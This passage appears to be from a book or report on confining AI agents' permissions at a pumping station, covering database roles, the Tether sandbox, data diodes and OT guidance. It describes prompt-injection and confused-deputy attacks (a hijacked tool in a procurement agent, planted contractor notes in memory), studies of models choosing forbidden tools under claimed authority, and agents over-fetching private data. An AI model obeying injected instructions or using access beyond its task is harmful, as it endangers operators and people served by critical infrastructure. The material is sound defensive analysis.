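AC4A relies on the application's supplier to describe its calls correctly. If the sensor database's supplier declared that "clear fault codes" needs only "read", AC4A would let the agent clear them. A write can get through only if the supplier describes a call wrongly or the user grants too much. The supplier's description is still a label, though a much more detailed one than a hint. If the user's grant is correct, it limits the damage from most mistakes in the description to a few resources.

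### The credential itself

The system that holds the data can enforce the limit without relying on any description of the tool. In most databases, an administrator can create a role, an account with its own list of rights, and grant it the right to read one table:

`GRANT SELECT ON sensor_history TO maintenance_agent;`

If the agent's database role has only read rights, the database rejects any attempt to insert, update or delete a reading, even if the model has misread its task, the harness is in the wrong mode or the supplier has mislabelled the tool. A write gets through only if the database has a flaw, the administrator has granted more rights than intended, or the agent has obtained another credential.

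Ocean, the assistant that Platonov and Turner built, had a query tool that accepted only a single SELECT. Checking the text of a query this way doesn't guarantee that it only reads, because in many databases a SELECT can call a stored function that writes. A read-only role usually blocks such writes, because the function runs with the caller's rights. But some databases also let a programmer mark a function to run with its owner's rights. Such a function can act as a confused deputy, so the administrator has to review which functions the role may call.

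Each of the station's three tools should have its own credential, so that the one for reading gives no access to the pumps. If the harness instead has a single powerful account and lets each tool use the part it needs, every limit depends on the harness again.

Credentials work only where the receiving system checks them. Modbus, an industrial protocol from 1979 that many controllers still use, has no authentication in its basic form, so any machine that can reach such a controller over the network can usually write to it. The read-only limit then has to be enforced by the network or by hardware that lets data flow in only one direction.

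### The shell, where one tool can do anything

All the checks on tools assume that a tool does roughly one thing. A shell, the text interface through which people run programs on a computer, breaks that assumption. An agent can use the same shell tool to list a folder, erase a disk or send a file to another company, depending on the command it enters. The only accurate label for the tool is therefore "not read-only, possibly destructive, open to the world". A harness that relies on this label must either ask for approval of every command or do without the tool.

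A permission system can try to sort commands by their text, as Claude Code does with its list of read-only commands. This works for simple commands, but the text of a command that runs a Python script shows little about what the script will do, and running the script to find out may cause the damage.

Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026), in *Tether*, published a way around this in November 2026. Their system, from Google DeepMind, Google and two American universities, runs the command first and decides afterwards whether its effects become real:

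1. Tether starts the command in a copy-on-write layer. The command sees the machine's files, but when it changes one, the new version goes into a temporary folder and the original stays as it was.
2. Tether records the command's system calls, the requests by which a program asks the operating system to open a file, write to it or connect to a network. A script needs these calls to delete a file just as an ordinary delete command does.
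3. A local proxy holds outgoing network requests.
4. From these records Tether infers a sequence of simple actions, such as "read", "copy", "delete" and "upload", and checks each against a written policy.
5. If every action passes, Tether saves the changed files and releases the requests. Otherwise it discards them.

The policy can depend on earlier events. In one example, an agent is allowed to upload a status report to an outside site. The agent then copies a confidential inventory over the report, and Tether marks the report as sensitive. When the agent tries the same upload again, Tether denies it. System calls don't show exactly which data went where, so if a script reads one file and then writes another, Tether treats the second as if it may contain data from the first.

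Sistla and colleagues replayed recorded runs of coding agents from two collections, some of them with a harmful side task. Tether blocked all 344 harmful runs within its scope and wrongly stopped 74 of 1,590 harmless ones, or 4.7 percent. In 50 of the 74, the agent had edited a protected file without being asked to, so some operators might have welcomed the interruption. On the same runs, the classifier from Claude Code's auto mode caught 91.6 percent of the harmful runs and stopped 9.7 percent of the harmless ones. When the researchers gave the classifier Tether's policy in writing, it caught 89.2 percent of the harmful runs and stopped 3.5 percent of the harmless ones.

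The perfect score covers only runs in which Tether could trace every action. It excludes background processes and database queries, though a stricter policy can block these altogether. It also excludes harmful edits to files that the agent was allowed to edit, because system calls don't show whether a line of code is good or bad. Sistla and colleagues had also refined their policy on traces from the benchmarks, so an organisation that writes its own policy can expect more mistakes at first.

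They proved in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, that no sequence of permitted actions can change a protected system file, apart from listed exceptions. The proof covers the policy but assumes that the inferred actions are correct. When another model attacked an early version, 40 percent of its attempts succeeded, partly because Tether didn't handle one way of giving a file a second name. After two rounds of repairs, none succeeded. A forbidden write can still get through if the operating system, the tracer, the proxy or the inference code has a flaw. Together, these contain much more code than Anderson's panel would have considered small.

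The policy for a plain read-only limit on files could be very short, since Tether can discard any layer in which a protected file has changed. A new pump speed can't be tried out in a temporary copy first, so the proxy has to recognise a command to the pump controller and drop it before it leaves the machine.

### The right to change permissions

To find out whether O'Hara, in Saltzer and Schroeder's example, could ever access file X, an auditor had to follow a chain of rights to change other rights. A large organisation has many such chains. For example, a program might create an account, the account might join a group, and the group might control a list of permissions.

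In 1976 Michael Harrison, Walter Ruzzo and Jeffrey Ullman asked whether a general method could follow all such chains. Their model was an access matrix with a fixed set of commands for changing it. Each command checks whether certain rights are present and, if they are, adds or removes rights, rows or columns. For example, a command can let a file's owner give a colleague "read" access. The method would have to determine whether any sequence of these commands could put a given right, such as "write", into a cell where it didn't belong.

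Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman proved that no procedure can answer this correctly for every matrix and every set of commands. Their proof uses the matrix to simulate a computer. Rows stand for positions in memory, rights stand for the symbols stored there, and each command carries out one step of a program. The commands are arranged so that the forbidden right appears exactly when the program finishes. Alan Turing had shown in 1936 that no procedure can determine for every program whether it will finish, so none can determine in every case whether the right will appear.

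An administrator can still get an answer for many specific systems. If no command can add rows or columns, the matrix has a finite number of possible states, and a computer could in principle try them all. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman also found a procedure for systems in which each command makes only one change. For an agent, the easiest solution is to give it no command that adds rights or creates accounts. Then its row can gain rights only if someone else adds them.

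Makers of coding agents apply this rule to their settings files. Codex can write inside the project folder, but its configuration subfolder remains read-only. Claude Code ignores a project's settings file if it would turn on auto mode or bypass mode. AC4A doesn't let agents modify their permissions unless a user allows it. Administrators can also limit what users may choose. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* shows a company rule that permits only the read-only and project-writing sandboxes.

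An agent may also get a command to run with someone else's rights by writing a file that people don't think of as a permission. OpenAI warns that Codex can write scripts, build steps and startup files that other tools or users may later run outside its sandbox.

The maintenance agent has no shell, but it can file work orders. It could file one asking an administrator for write access to the pump settings "for calibration". If the administrator agrees without checking, the agent is no longer limited to reading.

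## Read-only copies and one-way data flow

Permission modes, gateways and database roles all refuse writes when they arrive. Another approach is to give the agent a read-only mirror, a copy of a system's data that it can query without access to the system itself. If the maintenance agent reads the sensor history from a mirror, a mislabelled tool or a wrong permission mode can at worst damage the mirror, which the station can replace.

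### Replicas, snapshots and branches

Database administrators can make copies in several ways, which differ in how fresh the data is and what happens to writes.

A replica is a second database server that receives a stream of changes from the main one and applies them in order. It often trails by a second or less, but falls further behind when the network is slow or the main server is busy. Most replicas refuse writes from anyone but the main server. The agent's queries run on the replica, so a request for ten years of readings slows the replica rather than the operators' screens.

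A snapshot preserves the data as it stood at one moment. It suits questions about the past, such as why pump 2 drew more power last week. Anyone who checks the agent's answer later can run the same query on the same data.

A branch is a copy that the agent may change. The database stores only the differences from the original, much as Tether does with files, so creating a branch is quick even for a very large database. An agent could use a branch to test whether a script for removing duplicate readings deletes the right rows. The original changes only if somebody merges the branch or runs the script again on the live data, and either step needs the same permission as any other write.

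These copies protect the original only if changes flow one way. Some databases replicate in both directions to let two offices edit the same records, so deleting a record from one copy also deletes it from the other. The copying software may also hold a credential for the main server, which the agent may be able to find and use if the harness runs on the same machine.

### The historian and the buffer zone

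Industrial plants have kept such copies for decades in a database called a historian, which collects readings from the controllers for maintenance staff, accountants and regulators. Engineers call the controllers and the machinery they run operational technology (OT), to distinguish them from the information technology (IT) in the offices.

*Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, published in January 2026 by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) with partners in six other countries, describes how to share a historian's data safely. The plant's historian sends its data one way to a second historian in a buffer zone, a separate stretch of network between the plant and the offices. Office programs query the second historian and never contact the plant. At the pumping station, the agent's tool for reading sensor history would call the second historian. The tool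 could keep its name and arguments, so the agent would work as before.

### Pull and push

An agent that pulls data opens a connection into the live system. The system then has to accept connections from outside, and every request runs software on it that may have flaws. The agent also decides how often to request data, which can be a problem for old equipment. *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (April 2026), a guide from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and four federal departments and bureaus, warns that ordinary active scanning can knock an older device offline.

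When the station pushes data, it controls what it sends and when, and it can refuse every incoming connection. NCSC recommends that all connections start from inside the plant for this reason. But a connection that the station opens still leaves a narrow return path for data unless something else blocks it. Under TCP, the internet's usual transport protocol, the receiver sends back confirmation of what it gets, and a hostile receiver could reply with something that exploits a flaw in the station's sending program.

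Sometimes an outsider has to reach the equipment, for example when a supplier repairs a controller remotely. NCSC recommends a brokered connection, in which a broker in the buffer zone relays the supplier's session. The station can open this route for one job and close it afterwards. While the route is open, the station's security depends on the broker, so NCSC wants the broker to have current updates and modern authentication.

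Permanent paths into control networks have become more dangerous. *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules* (Greig, 2026) reports attacks on hundreds of water systems in at least 12 US states. Many of the affected devices should never have been on the internet, had default passwords or none, and shared a network with unrelated systems. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) describes a laboratory test in which AI models got from a breach at the network's edge to an industrial control network in just over 16 minutes.

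### How a data diode works

A data diode is a device that lets data through in only one direction. Stevens (1999), in *An Implementation of an Optical Data Diode*, a report from Australia's defence research organisation, describes one built from ordinary fibre-optic parts:

1. In a normal fibre link, each computer has a transceiver with a light source for sending and a light sensor for receiving. Two fibres join them, each running from one computer's light source to the other's sensor.
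2. The builder installs only the fibre that runs from the sender's light source to the receiver's sensor. The receiver's light source connects to nothing.
3. The sender's transceiver now detects no incoming light and treats the link as broken. A third transceiver on the sender's side shines a steady signal into its sensor. This signal carries no data, and the third transceiver has no connection to the receiver.
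4. The sending program transmits its data without waiting for a reply.

Data can flow only one way because there is no fibre to carry it back, and no software setting can change that. Stevens points out that this holds even if both computers run malicious software. An engineer quoted in Sandia's *One-way network link keeps systems secure* says a similar link is completely one-way because its photodetector can't emit light.

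A data diode comes closer to Anderson's reference monitor than any software check on a tool call. All data on the link has to pass through the diode, and an inspector can verify this by looking at the cables. The diode is tamper-proof only if nobody can reach the cables, so it needs a locked cabinet. It also protects only its own link, so commands can still reach the pump controller if a contractor has left a modem attached to it.

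Jones and Bowersox, in *Secure Data Export and Auditing using Data Diodes*, describe a one-way link that is even easier to inspect. They designed it so that election offices could publish results without exposing the computer that counts the votes, and so that observers with little technical knowledge could check the link. They rejected fibre optics because it is hard to see which way the data travels without taking the device apart. Their diode had fewer than 20 simple components and fitted in a mint tin. It ran reliably at 9,600 bits per second, or about 960 characters per second. At 40 characters per sensor reading, that allows 24 readings a second, which might be enough for a small pumping station.

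Military users usually point a diode into a secret network, so that data can enter but no secrets can leave. Stevens also described the reverse, in which a tightly controlled network sends data out and nothing can come in. A pumping station needs this second arrangement, mainly to keep outsiders from controlling the pumps.

### What the station loses

Most network software depends on replies. Scott (2015), in *Tactical Data Diodes in Industrial Automation and Control Systems*, built a data diode, which passes data in only one direction, and tried to send a file through it. The diode blocked the reply that would normally give the sending computer the receiver's hardware address, so Scott entered the address by hand. Then the file-transfer program stopped because it received no confirmation of its first packet. Scott replaced it with a script that paused for ten milliseconds after each packet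 and then sent the next one without waiting for confirmation.

Commercial products hide these difficulties by placing a proxy, a small go-between computer, at each end. The proxy on the station's side replies to the historian as if it were the receiver, so the historian may record a successful delivery when the data has only reached the proxy.

Stevens's software uses serial numbers to detect losses. It sends a short announcement of what is coming, then the data, then a notice that the transmission is complete. If an item never arrives, the receiving computer adds its number to a list, and a person takes the list to the sending side and has the item sent again. The list can't travel electronically, because that would create a return channel. Jones and Bowersox avoid this manual step by transmitting all the results repeatedly, so that a record lost in one round arrives in a later one. Stevens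 cites experiments in which data crossed without loss at up to 98 percent of the link's theoretical capacity, given large enough buffers and a high priority for the receiving program.

Replicating a database takes more work, because the two servers normally send messages both ways throughout the process. With a diode, the sender has to transmit a complete copy and then every later change, which the receiver applies to its copy. If a change is lost, the copy may stay wrong until the next complete transfer. A lost message does less damage to a sensor history, because new readings don't alter old ones and the loss only leaves a gap.

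The agent also can no longer request anything from the station. If the station sends one-minute averages but the agent needs second-by-second pressure readings to identify a sticking valve, someone at the station has to change what it sends.

Nobody can remotely restart a frozen controller or install an update through an outward-facing diode, so the station must send a technician or open a brokered connection. Adding a second diode that points inwards restores two-way traffic and most of the risk. NCSC calls this an "anti-pattern" when software on the trusted side has to process whatever comes in. A diode can still be useful during an attack, because the station can cut its other connections and keep sending readings, so people outside can see what the pumps are doing.

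### Official guidance on AI in industrial plants

In December 2025, CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre, with agencies from five other countries, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. The guidance covers both AI agents and older kinds of machine learning. It places language models mainly on business networks, where they may work on data exported from the plant, and predictive models closer to the machines.

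The agencies prefer push-based or brokered designs that move only "required features or summaries" out of the plant and give the AI system no persistent way in. For data that has to reach a business network, they recommend one-way transfer and audited staging buffers, where outgoing data waits before it moves on. At the pumping station, software could use this pause to remove fields the agent doesn't need and record what leaves.

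The agencies' example of good oversight is a predictive-maintenance system with read-only access to data that the plant sends out. The system recommends when to take equipment out of service. A statistical check flags predictions far outside the usual range, and operators follow the results on a dashboard, preferably within the screens they already use. The agencies also call for limits on the system's network connections, regular attempts by testers to break it, and logs of its inputs and outputs.

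CISA and ASD's ACSC distinguish more passive AI systems, which make recommendations, from active ones, which directly influence control. Operators can put a passive system's recommendations through their existing procedure for approving changes. Active systems need more caution because a problem can escalate before anyone notices. Where AI updates control logic, the agencies suggest triggers that bring in a person, such as a safety threshold or a reading from a different sensor. They advise limiting active control without a human in the loop, partly because AI may not meet a plant's timing requirements. They want every AI-enabled process to be able to fall back to conventional automation or manual operation. They write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these plants.

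"Passive" here describes how the agent's output reaches the plant. The agent's access is separate, and a station should decide both. An agent that holds a live credential for the pump controller but has so far only written reports is passive in the agencies' sense, yet one mistaken tool call could make it active. An agent connected only to a mirror can't become active by itself.

Later guidance is similar. NCSC's January principles state that monitoring and analytics systems should have no direct control over equipment. In April, CISA described traffic in these plants as mainly one-way, with OT systems pushing data out, and listed data diodes among the tools for enforcing that direction. It also described read and write permissions for individual data points inside a controller, so a program could read pump 2's speed but not set it. But CISA cautions against buying equipment that relies on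 isolation alone, because people bridge supposedly isolated networks and misconfigure their boundaries.

### A tank that fills in ten minutes

A mirror is always somewhat out of date, and how much that matters depends on the decision. Suppose the station's mirror lags by 60 seconds, and the tank that pump 2 empties would go from empty to full in ten minutes if the pump stopped. The level can rise 10 percentage points before the mirror shows it. When the mirror shows 50 percent, the tank may be 60 percent full, and when it shows 90 percent, the tank may already be overflowing.

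Let *r* be the fastest rate at which the level can rise, *d* the mirror's lag, and *a* the time from the moment a reading appears until somebody's response stops the rise. To prevent an overflow, the response has to begin when the mirror shows no more than

100 − *r* × (*d* + *a*) percent.

Suppose the agent takes 30 seconds to notice a high level and write a warning, the operator takes two minutes to check it and start a standby pump, and the pump needs another 30 seconds to take effect. Then *a* is 3 minutes, and the agent has to warn at 100 − 10 × (1 + 3) = 60 percent. The table compares this with other responses.

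| Response | Time to take effect | Latest trigger on live data | Latest trigger on the mirror |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Controller starts the standby pump** | 6 seconds | 99% | 89% |
| **Operator starts it after the agent's warning** | 3 minutes | 70% | 60% |
| **Crew drives out to the station** | 20 minutes | too late | too late |

The lag adds 10 points to the safety margin in each of the first two rows, but it matters much more in the first, where the margin grows from 1 point to 11. Fast automatic responses belong in the station's own controller, which reads the live sensor. The lag affects the agent's warning comparatively little, since most of the delay comes from people and pumps. For maintenance, the lag hardly matters. One of the agencies' examples is a system meant to detect generator failures 30 days ahead, and a minute is one part in 43,200 of that time.

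The station has to base the agent's warning threshold on the longest lag, not the average. If it sends readings in batches once a minute and each batch takes a minute to appear, the newest reading is two minutes old just before the next batch arrives, so the agent would have to warn at 50 percent.

Delay can also lead to overcorrection. Suppose the operator speeds up pump 2 on the agent's advice and the agent checks the tank level every 15 seconds. Its next three checks all show the level from before the change. Unless it is told to wait, the agent may conclude that the advice didn't work and recommend an even higher speed.

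### Wrong, old and confidential data

If the link fails altogether, a mirror may keep showing the last value it received. Suppose the link fails when the tank is 45 percent full, and pump 2 stops a moment later. When the tank overflows five and a half minutes after that, the mirror still shows 45 percent. The agent may mistake the unchanging reading for a stable level and report that all is well.

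To prevent this, the station should attach the time of measurement to each reading, and the agent's tool should return an error if the newest reading is more than, say, two minutes old. Ordinary code can check this more reliably than a model that has to notice an old date in a long table. Stevens also proposed that the sender regularly transmit a list of everything it has sent. The receiver can then find out what it missed, and can alert somebody if the list doesn't arrive on time.

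A mirror is also another place data can leak from. CISA and ASD's ACSC are particularly concerned about network diagrams, equipment lists and safety documents, which remain useful to an attacker for years. Pressure and flow readings can reveal how a plant operates, and if a developer trains a model on them, they may persist in the model. An outward-facing diode doesn't prevent such leaks, because the data travels in the permitted direction. The station therefore has to select data before sending it, and the mirror needs its own access rules. The maintenance agent needs pump readings, but it doesn't need wiring diagrams or a technician's note that contains a password. The diode also lets through text as easily as numbers, so an outside contractor's notes can carry hidden instructions across it.

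Even a fresh and complete copy can be wrong, because it reproduces whatever readings the plant sends. The Stuxnet malware, discovered in 2010, recorded normal readings at a uranium enrichment plant in Iran and replayed them to the operators' screens while it damaged the centrifuges. A copy of those readings would also have shown the centrifuges running normally.

The best protection against false readings is a measurement that doesn't pass through the same controller. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend training staff to check AI output against other sources, such as vibration sensors, voltage readings and their own senses. The station could compare pump 2's reported speed with the electricity meter's reading, since a pump reported as idle shouldn't be drawing full power. This works only if an attacker can't falsify the meter's reading as well.

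### The way back through people

A diode stops data from returning over its own cable, but information can return by other routes. Jones and Bowersox give the example of an office that has no network link to its election computer, so staff carry results out on a thumb drive. If they reuse the drive for the next batch, it can carry malicious software back to that computer. Paper or write-once discs would be safe, but Jones and Bowersox thought many offices might find these cumbersome enough to cheat, so they developed their one-way link.

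The most important return route at the pumping station is the duty operator, who may enter a pump speed that the agent has recommended. This is useful when the recommendation is good, so the station can't just block the route, but it can slow it down and have more people look at the recommendations.

CISA's April guide describes a thorough version of the procedure plants use to approve changes to their systems. Engineers check whether the change is technically sound, and other reviewers consider its effects on safety, operations and maintenance. A manager then authorizes it, and staff back up the system before and after the change. This procedure would suit an agent's proposal to alter the logic that starts the standby pump. It would be far too slow for an ordinary change of speed, where an operator provides the safeguard by checking the live gauge first.

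The agent's tool for reading sensor history works through the mirror. The work-order queue can sit on the office network, so filing an order sends nothing into the station's controls. The third tool, which changes pump settings, can't work through an outward-facing diode. If the station adds an inbound connection for it, the mirror no longer keeps the agent away from the pumps, and the station again depends on credentials and on checks before each command.

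## Instructions in plain language as part of the agent's program

An administrator who lets a program change pump settings normally relies on what its code does. Suppose a conventional control program starts the standby pump when the tank is 90 percent full. An engineer can read the code, test it at 89 and 91 percent, and confirm that it contains no other command to a pump. The maintenance agent's harness is also ordinary code, but an engineer who has read every line still can't predict when the agent will change a pump's speed, because that depends on the text the model receives, much of which arrives after the review.

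This leads to an argument with three premises:

1. People grant rights to a program on the strength of what its reviewed code does.
2. What an agent does depends on text that people and other programs supply at run time.
3. Those suppliers have different rights, and some have fewer than the agent.

If all three are true, the agent's rights are partly available to whoever writes its input.

The premise about reviewed code is an ideal, since most organisations buy programs whose code they never read. But they still rely on someone having reviewed the code, and on the program behaving in use as it did in testing.

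The control program, like other ordinary programs, depends on its input, but it uses the tank level only to choose among actions that a programmer wrote down. A sentence in an agent's input can lead the agent to make any sequence of calls that its tools permit. In this respect an agent resembles a script interpreter, which carries out whatever script it receives. A sensible administrator would not let an outside contractor supply scripts to an interpreter with write access to the pumps.

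The comparison is imperfect because an interpreter runs every valid script, whereas a model often ignores an instruction that comes from the wrong source. This is one reason for the word "partly" in the conclusion. The other is that no text can make an agent use a permission that its harness doesn't have.

### The compiler that overwrote the bills

The term "confused deputy" comes from an accident that involved no AI. *The Confused Deputy*, a short 1988 article by Hardy, describes a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. The compiler ran at Tymshare, which sold time on shared computers, and users could name a file to receive its debugging output. Tymshare also wanted the compiler to keep statistics in a file in a system directory, so it gave the compiler permission to write to any file there.

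The same directory held the company's billing records. One user told the compiler to write its debugging output to the billing file. The operating system checked whether the compiler could write there, found the licence and allowed it. The compiler then overwrote the billing records with debugging output, although the user had no right to change them.

Hardy considered making the compiler check the file names it received, but users had good reasons to name files in other directories, and the billing file wasn't the only sensitive one. He thought the problem was that the compiler had authority from two sources, its user and its own licence, and could not specify which one it was using for a particular write. Tymshare added a way to choose between the two, but some of its applications needed more than two.

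Hardy's remedy was the capability, the unforgeable ticket that Saltzer and Schroeder described. The compiler would hold one capability for the statistics file, and the user would supply another for the debugging file. A user without access to the bills can't supply a capability for them, so the accident can't happen.

The station can use part of this remedy. When the duty operator makes a request, the harness can act with the operator's rights instead of its own, much as the repaired Ocean used each employee's access to answer that employee. Tymshare's programmers knew which line of code wrote debugging output and which wrote statistics, so they could have attached the right capability to each. An agent's tool call, however, may result from a combination of the operator's request, the standing instructions and a contractor's note, and the call doesn't show how much each contributed. Capabilities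 can therefore limit what the agent touches while it serves the operator, but separating the operator's influence from the contractor's requires further rules about what untrusted text can affect.

### The procurement agent

The guidance on agents from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners applies Hardy's term to a hypothetical company whose agent approves purchases and writes to suppliers. To avoid friction, the company gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews these permissions only once, at deployment. Over time, other agents come to trust its output. An attacker then takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow and uses carefully worded requests to get contracts changed and payments approved. No alarm goes off, because the logs show a trusted agent doing things it has permission to do.

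The Tymshare user could choose only which file the compiler would overwrite, because the compiler's code fixed the rest. The attacker in the procurement case can also choose the action, since they can use plain language to request anything the agent is able to do. The potential damage therefore depends on all the agent's rights, including those unrelated to the tool the attacker took over.

In another of the agencies' scenarios, a customer-support agent checks its permissions at start-up and then keeps relying on those old results. The agencies recommend checking permissions on every request. That would help with the support agent, but it would do little about the procurement agent, which still has every permission it uses. The company would also have to deny the agent that pays invoices permission to change contracts, and require a person to approve large payments.

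### Texts that act as instructions

A review of an agent has to cover more than its standing instructions (the system prompt), because at least six kinds of text can change what the agent does.

| Text | Who can write it | When it can change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **System prompt** | the developer or operator | when either edits it |
| **User's request** | anyone who may use the agent | at every turn |
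| **Tool descriptions** | whoever runs the tool server | whenever the harness fetches the list |
| **Skill and project files** | anyone who can edit the folder | at any time |
| **Memory** | the agent, from what it read earlier | after any session |
| **Tool results** | anyone whose words end up in the data | at every call |

Skill files are written procedures, such as how to diagnose a worn bearing, that an agent loads when a task calls for them. Project files are notes that an agent reads when it starts work in a folder. An extra line in a skill file can change the agent's behaviour as much as an extra line of code. But both kinds of file look like documentation, and an organisation may give edit access to many people who are not allowed to change the harness.

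A tool's description can affect whether an agent chooses it, even when nobody has tampered with the description. The agencies warn that models choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often, and they recommend a standard format without persuasive language. If two suppliers each offer the station a tool for diagnosing pumps, the agent may choose the tool with the more persuasive description.

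An instruction can remain in an agent's memory after its source is deleted. Suppose the agent reads a contractor's note that pump 2 no longer needs its speed limit, and saves this as a fact about the station. In a session the next month, the agent finds this among its own notes, without the contractor's name. Deleting the contractor's note at that point does not remove the saved copy.

The station can treat some of these texts like code. A second engineer can approve each edit to the system prompt and skill files, and the harness can refuse to load unapproved versions. The agencies recommend cryptographic signatures for authorized instructions, which let software detect later changes. This approach doesn't work for requests or sensor notes, because nobody can review them in advance.

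For those, developers rely mainly on training models to follow an instruction hierarchy, in which the system prompt outranks the user and both outrank text that a tool returns. The agencies recommend structuring an agent's input around such a hierarchy. However, a model's adherence to the hierarchy is a learned tendency, so its strength has to be measured.

### A list of permitted tools in the prompt

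The simplest way to write a permission in plain language is to list the tools an agent may call and forbid the rest. *Prompts Don't Protect* (Uppala, 2026) tested this in May 2026 on two small open models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, and on Claude Haiku 4.5, a fast, inexpensive model from Anthropic.

Uppala built a catalogue of 507 tools and wrote 200 tasks, each designed to lead an agent to use a tool outside its role. For example, an analytics agent might get a request for a refund, which only a payments agent may issue. The model saw between 71 and 182 tools at once and had to pick one. In one condition, it was not told which tools it was allowed to use. In another, the system prompt listed the permitted tools by name and forbade all others. In the last, a proxy between the model and the tools removed the forbidden ones from the list before the model saw it.

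| Model | No guidance | Written list | Forbidden tools removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Qwen 2.5 7B** | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |
| **Llama 3.1 8B** | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| **Claude Haiku 4.5** | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |

The percentages are the share of tasks in which the model chose a forbidden tool. The paper's abstract describes rates of 48 to 68 percent as occurring "even when explicitly instructed not to", but they come from the condition without guidance, so they indicate how readily the models chose these tools when not told to avoid them. Only the column for the written list measures disobedience, which varied widely between models. Qwen still chose a forbidden tool in 74 of the 200 tasks, and Llama did so in 8.

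Claims of authority were especially effective against Haiku. In 50 of the tasks, the writer claimed special permission, for example by saying they were the chief financial officer, and the model could not check who was writing. Without guidance, Haiku chose a forbidden tool in 96 percent of these tasks. The written list reduced this to 22 percent, which was still Haiku's worst result in that condition. Qwen had the most trouble with requests that only implied the forbidden action, and chose a forbidden tool in 58 percent of them despite the list.

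The experiment was harder on the models than ordinary use would be, because they had to call a tool. Uppala also ran a version in which they could decline, using 100 requests that no permitted tool could satisfy. With the written list, Haiku called no tool in 99 percent of these cases, Qwen in 35 percent and Llama in 13 percent. So Haiku's 11.5 percent probably overstates how often it would break the rule if it could refuse. But Haiku may have been cautious about tools in general, since it also completed fewer than 20 percent of the legitimate requests in that test. Llama had obeyed the list best when forced to call a tool, but when free to decline, it usually called one anyway.

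#### Why removing the tool gives zero

The zeros in the last column follow from the test's design. A violation means choosing a tool from the forbidden set, and the proxy had removed all of those tools from the list, so no choice from the list could be a violation, whatever the model or the wording of the request. Because a model can still name a hidden tool, the proxy also checks each call. In Uppala's test setup, filtering the list took about 1.5 milliseconds, which is negligible next to the time a model needs to answer.

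This guarantee covers only the boundary between permitted and forbidden tools. It doesn't prevent an agent from misusing a permitted tool, and it fails if somebody labels a payments tool as analytics. Uppala also excludes stolen signing keys, tampering with the catalogue, and cases where an agent passes work to another agent with broader rights.

### Overreach without an attacker

An agent can exceed its task even when nobody is trying to mislead it. *OVERACT* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) measures how much more private data agents open than a request requires. Its benchmark has 720 requests in eight areas, including banking, healthcare and smart homes. Each area has six read-only tools. Two annotators determined the smallest set of tools that would satisfy the literal words of each request.

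The main score is a ratio:

number of tools the agent called ÷ number of tools in the smallest sufficient set

A ratio of 1 means the agent called as many tools as it needed, and a ratio of 2 means twice as many. Since an agent could get a low ratio by skipping necessary calls, Zhang and colleagues also report the share of necessary tools it called.

All seven models tested, from the Qwen, DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi families, overreached, with average ratios from 1.18 for DeepSeek-v3 to 2.39 for DeepSeek-v4-Pro. DeepSeek-v3 also skipped a fifth of the necessary tools, so its low ratio makes it look better than it was. The overall average was 1.72, or about 0.7 unnecessary calls per request.

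The wording of the request mattered most. The models called almost exactly the tools they needed when requests were precise, but about 2.7 times as many as necessary when requests were vague. When asked for "an update on my finances", one agent retrieved the current account balance and then the savings balance, transactions, bank cards and the account holder's details. Changing the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, made no measurable difference.

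Zhang and colleagues deliberately chose a strict standard, which may count some wanted calls as extra. A person who asks about "my finances", for example, probably wants more than one balance. They asked people to judge 340 of the extra calls. The judges didn't want 71 percent of them, wanted 12 percent and were neutral about the rest. The unwanted share was 93 percent for precise requests and 64 percent for vague ones. So the benchmark somewhat overstates the problem for vague requests, but even there most of the extra calls were unwanted.

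#### Why a model might call too much

Zhang and colleagues offer an explanation in terms of costs. Let *θ* be the probability that a request needs a certain tool, *m* the cost of missing a needed tool and *u* the cost of an unneeded call. Calling the tool is worthwhile when *θm* is greater than (1 − *θ*)*u*, which is the same as

*θ* > *u* / (*m* + *u*).

If training has penalised incomplete answers nine times as heavily as unnecessary calls, the threshold is 1 / (9 + 1), or 10 percent, and the model calls any tool more likely than that to be needed. A vague request puts more tools above the threshold, which fits the results. Zhang and colleagues present this as an interpretation, not an established account of what happens inside the models.

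#### Written limits without an adversary

They then added different instructions to the system prompt. The table shows averages over all seven models.

| Instruction | Ratio | Necessary tools called |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Use only the tools on this exact list** | 0.96 | 95% |
| **Do only what the user explicitly asks** | 1.42 | 89% |
| **Access the minimum data necessary** | 1.18 | 86% |
| **First state what the user is asking for** | 1.74 | 96% |
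| **Ask a question if the request is ambiguous** | 1.09 | 74% |

The exact list worked best, and the models hardly ever went outside it. In Uppala's experiment, a similar list failed in 4 to 37 percent of cases. The models differ, so the comparison is only suggestive, but models may follow a written list much less reliably when something in the request pushes them to go outside it.

An exact list also requires somebody to know in advance which tools a request needs. When Zhang and colleagues added unnecessary tools to the list, the models made more unnecessary calls, roughly in proportion to the number added. For the station, this is a practical argument for least privilege, because an agent with permissions it doesn't need will tend to use them, even in routine work for an honest user.

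Asking a question first also reduced overreach. This approach scored low on necessary calls partly because the benchmark provides no answers to the agent's questions, which a duty operator could answer in a few seconds.

Asking models to justify each planned call was less useful than asking them to remove calls that the request didn't justify. On the less precise requests, four models had an average ratio of 2.28. The ratio rose to 2.42 when they had to justify their calls, fell to 1.74 when they had to remove unjustified ones, and fell to 1.68 when they had to do both. Doing both also reduced the amount of private data opened unnecessarily by 43 percent, but the models called slightly fewer of the tools they needed.

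A read-only limit would not have stopped any of these extra calls, just as it didn't stop Ocean's leak. But there was no confused deputy here, since the user had a right to all the data. The agents' behavior still depended heavily on how somebody phrased a sentence, which supports the premise that run-time text is part of the program.

### Does fixed code deserve more trust?

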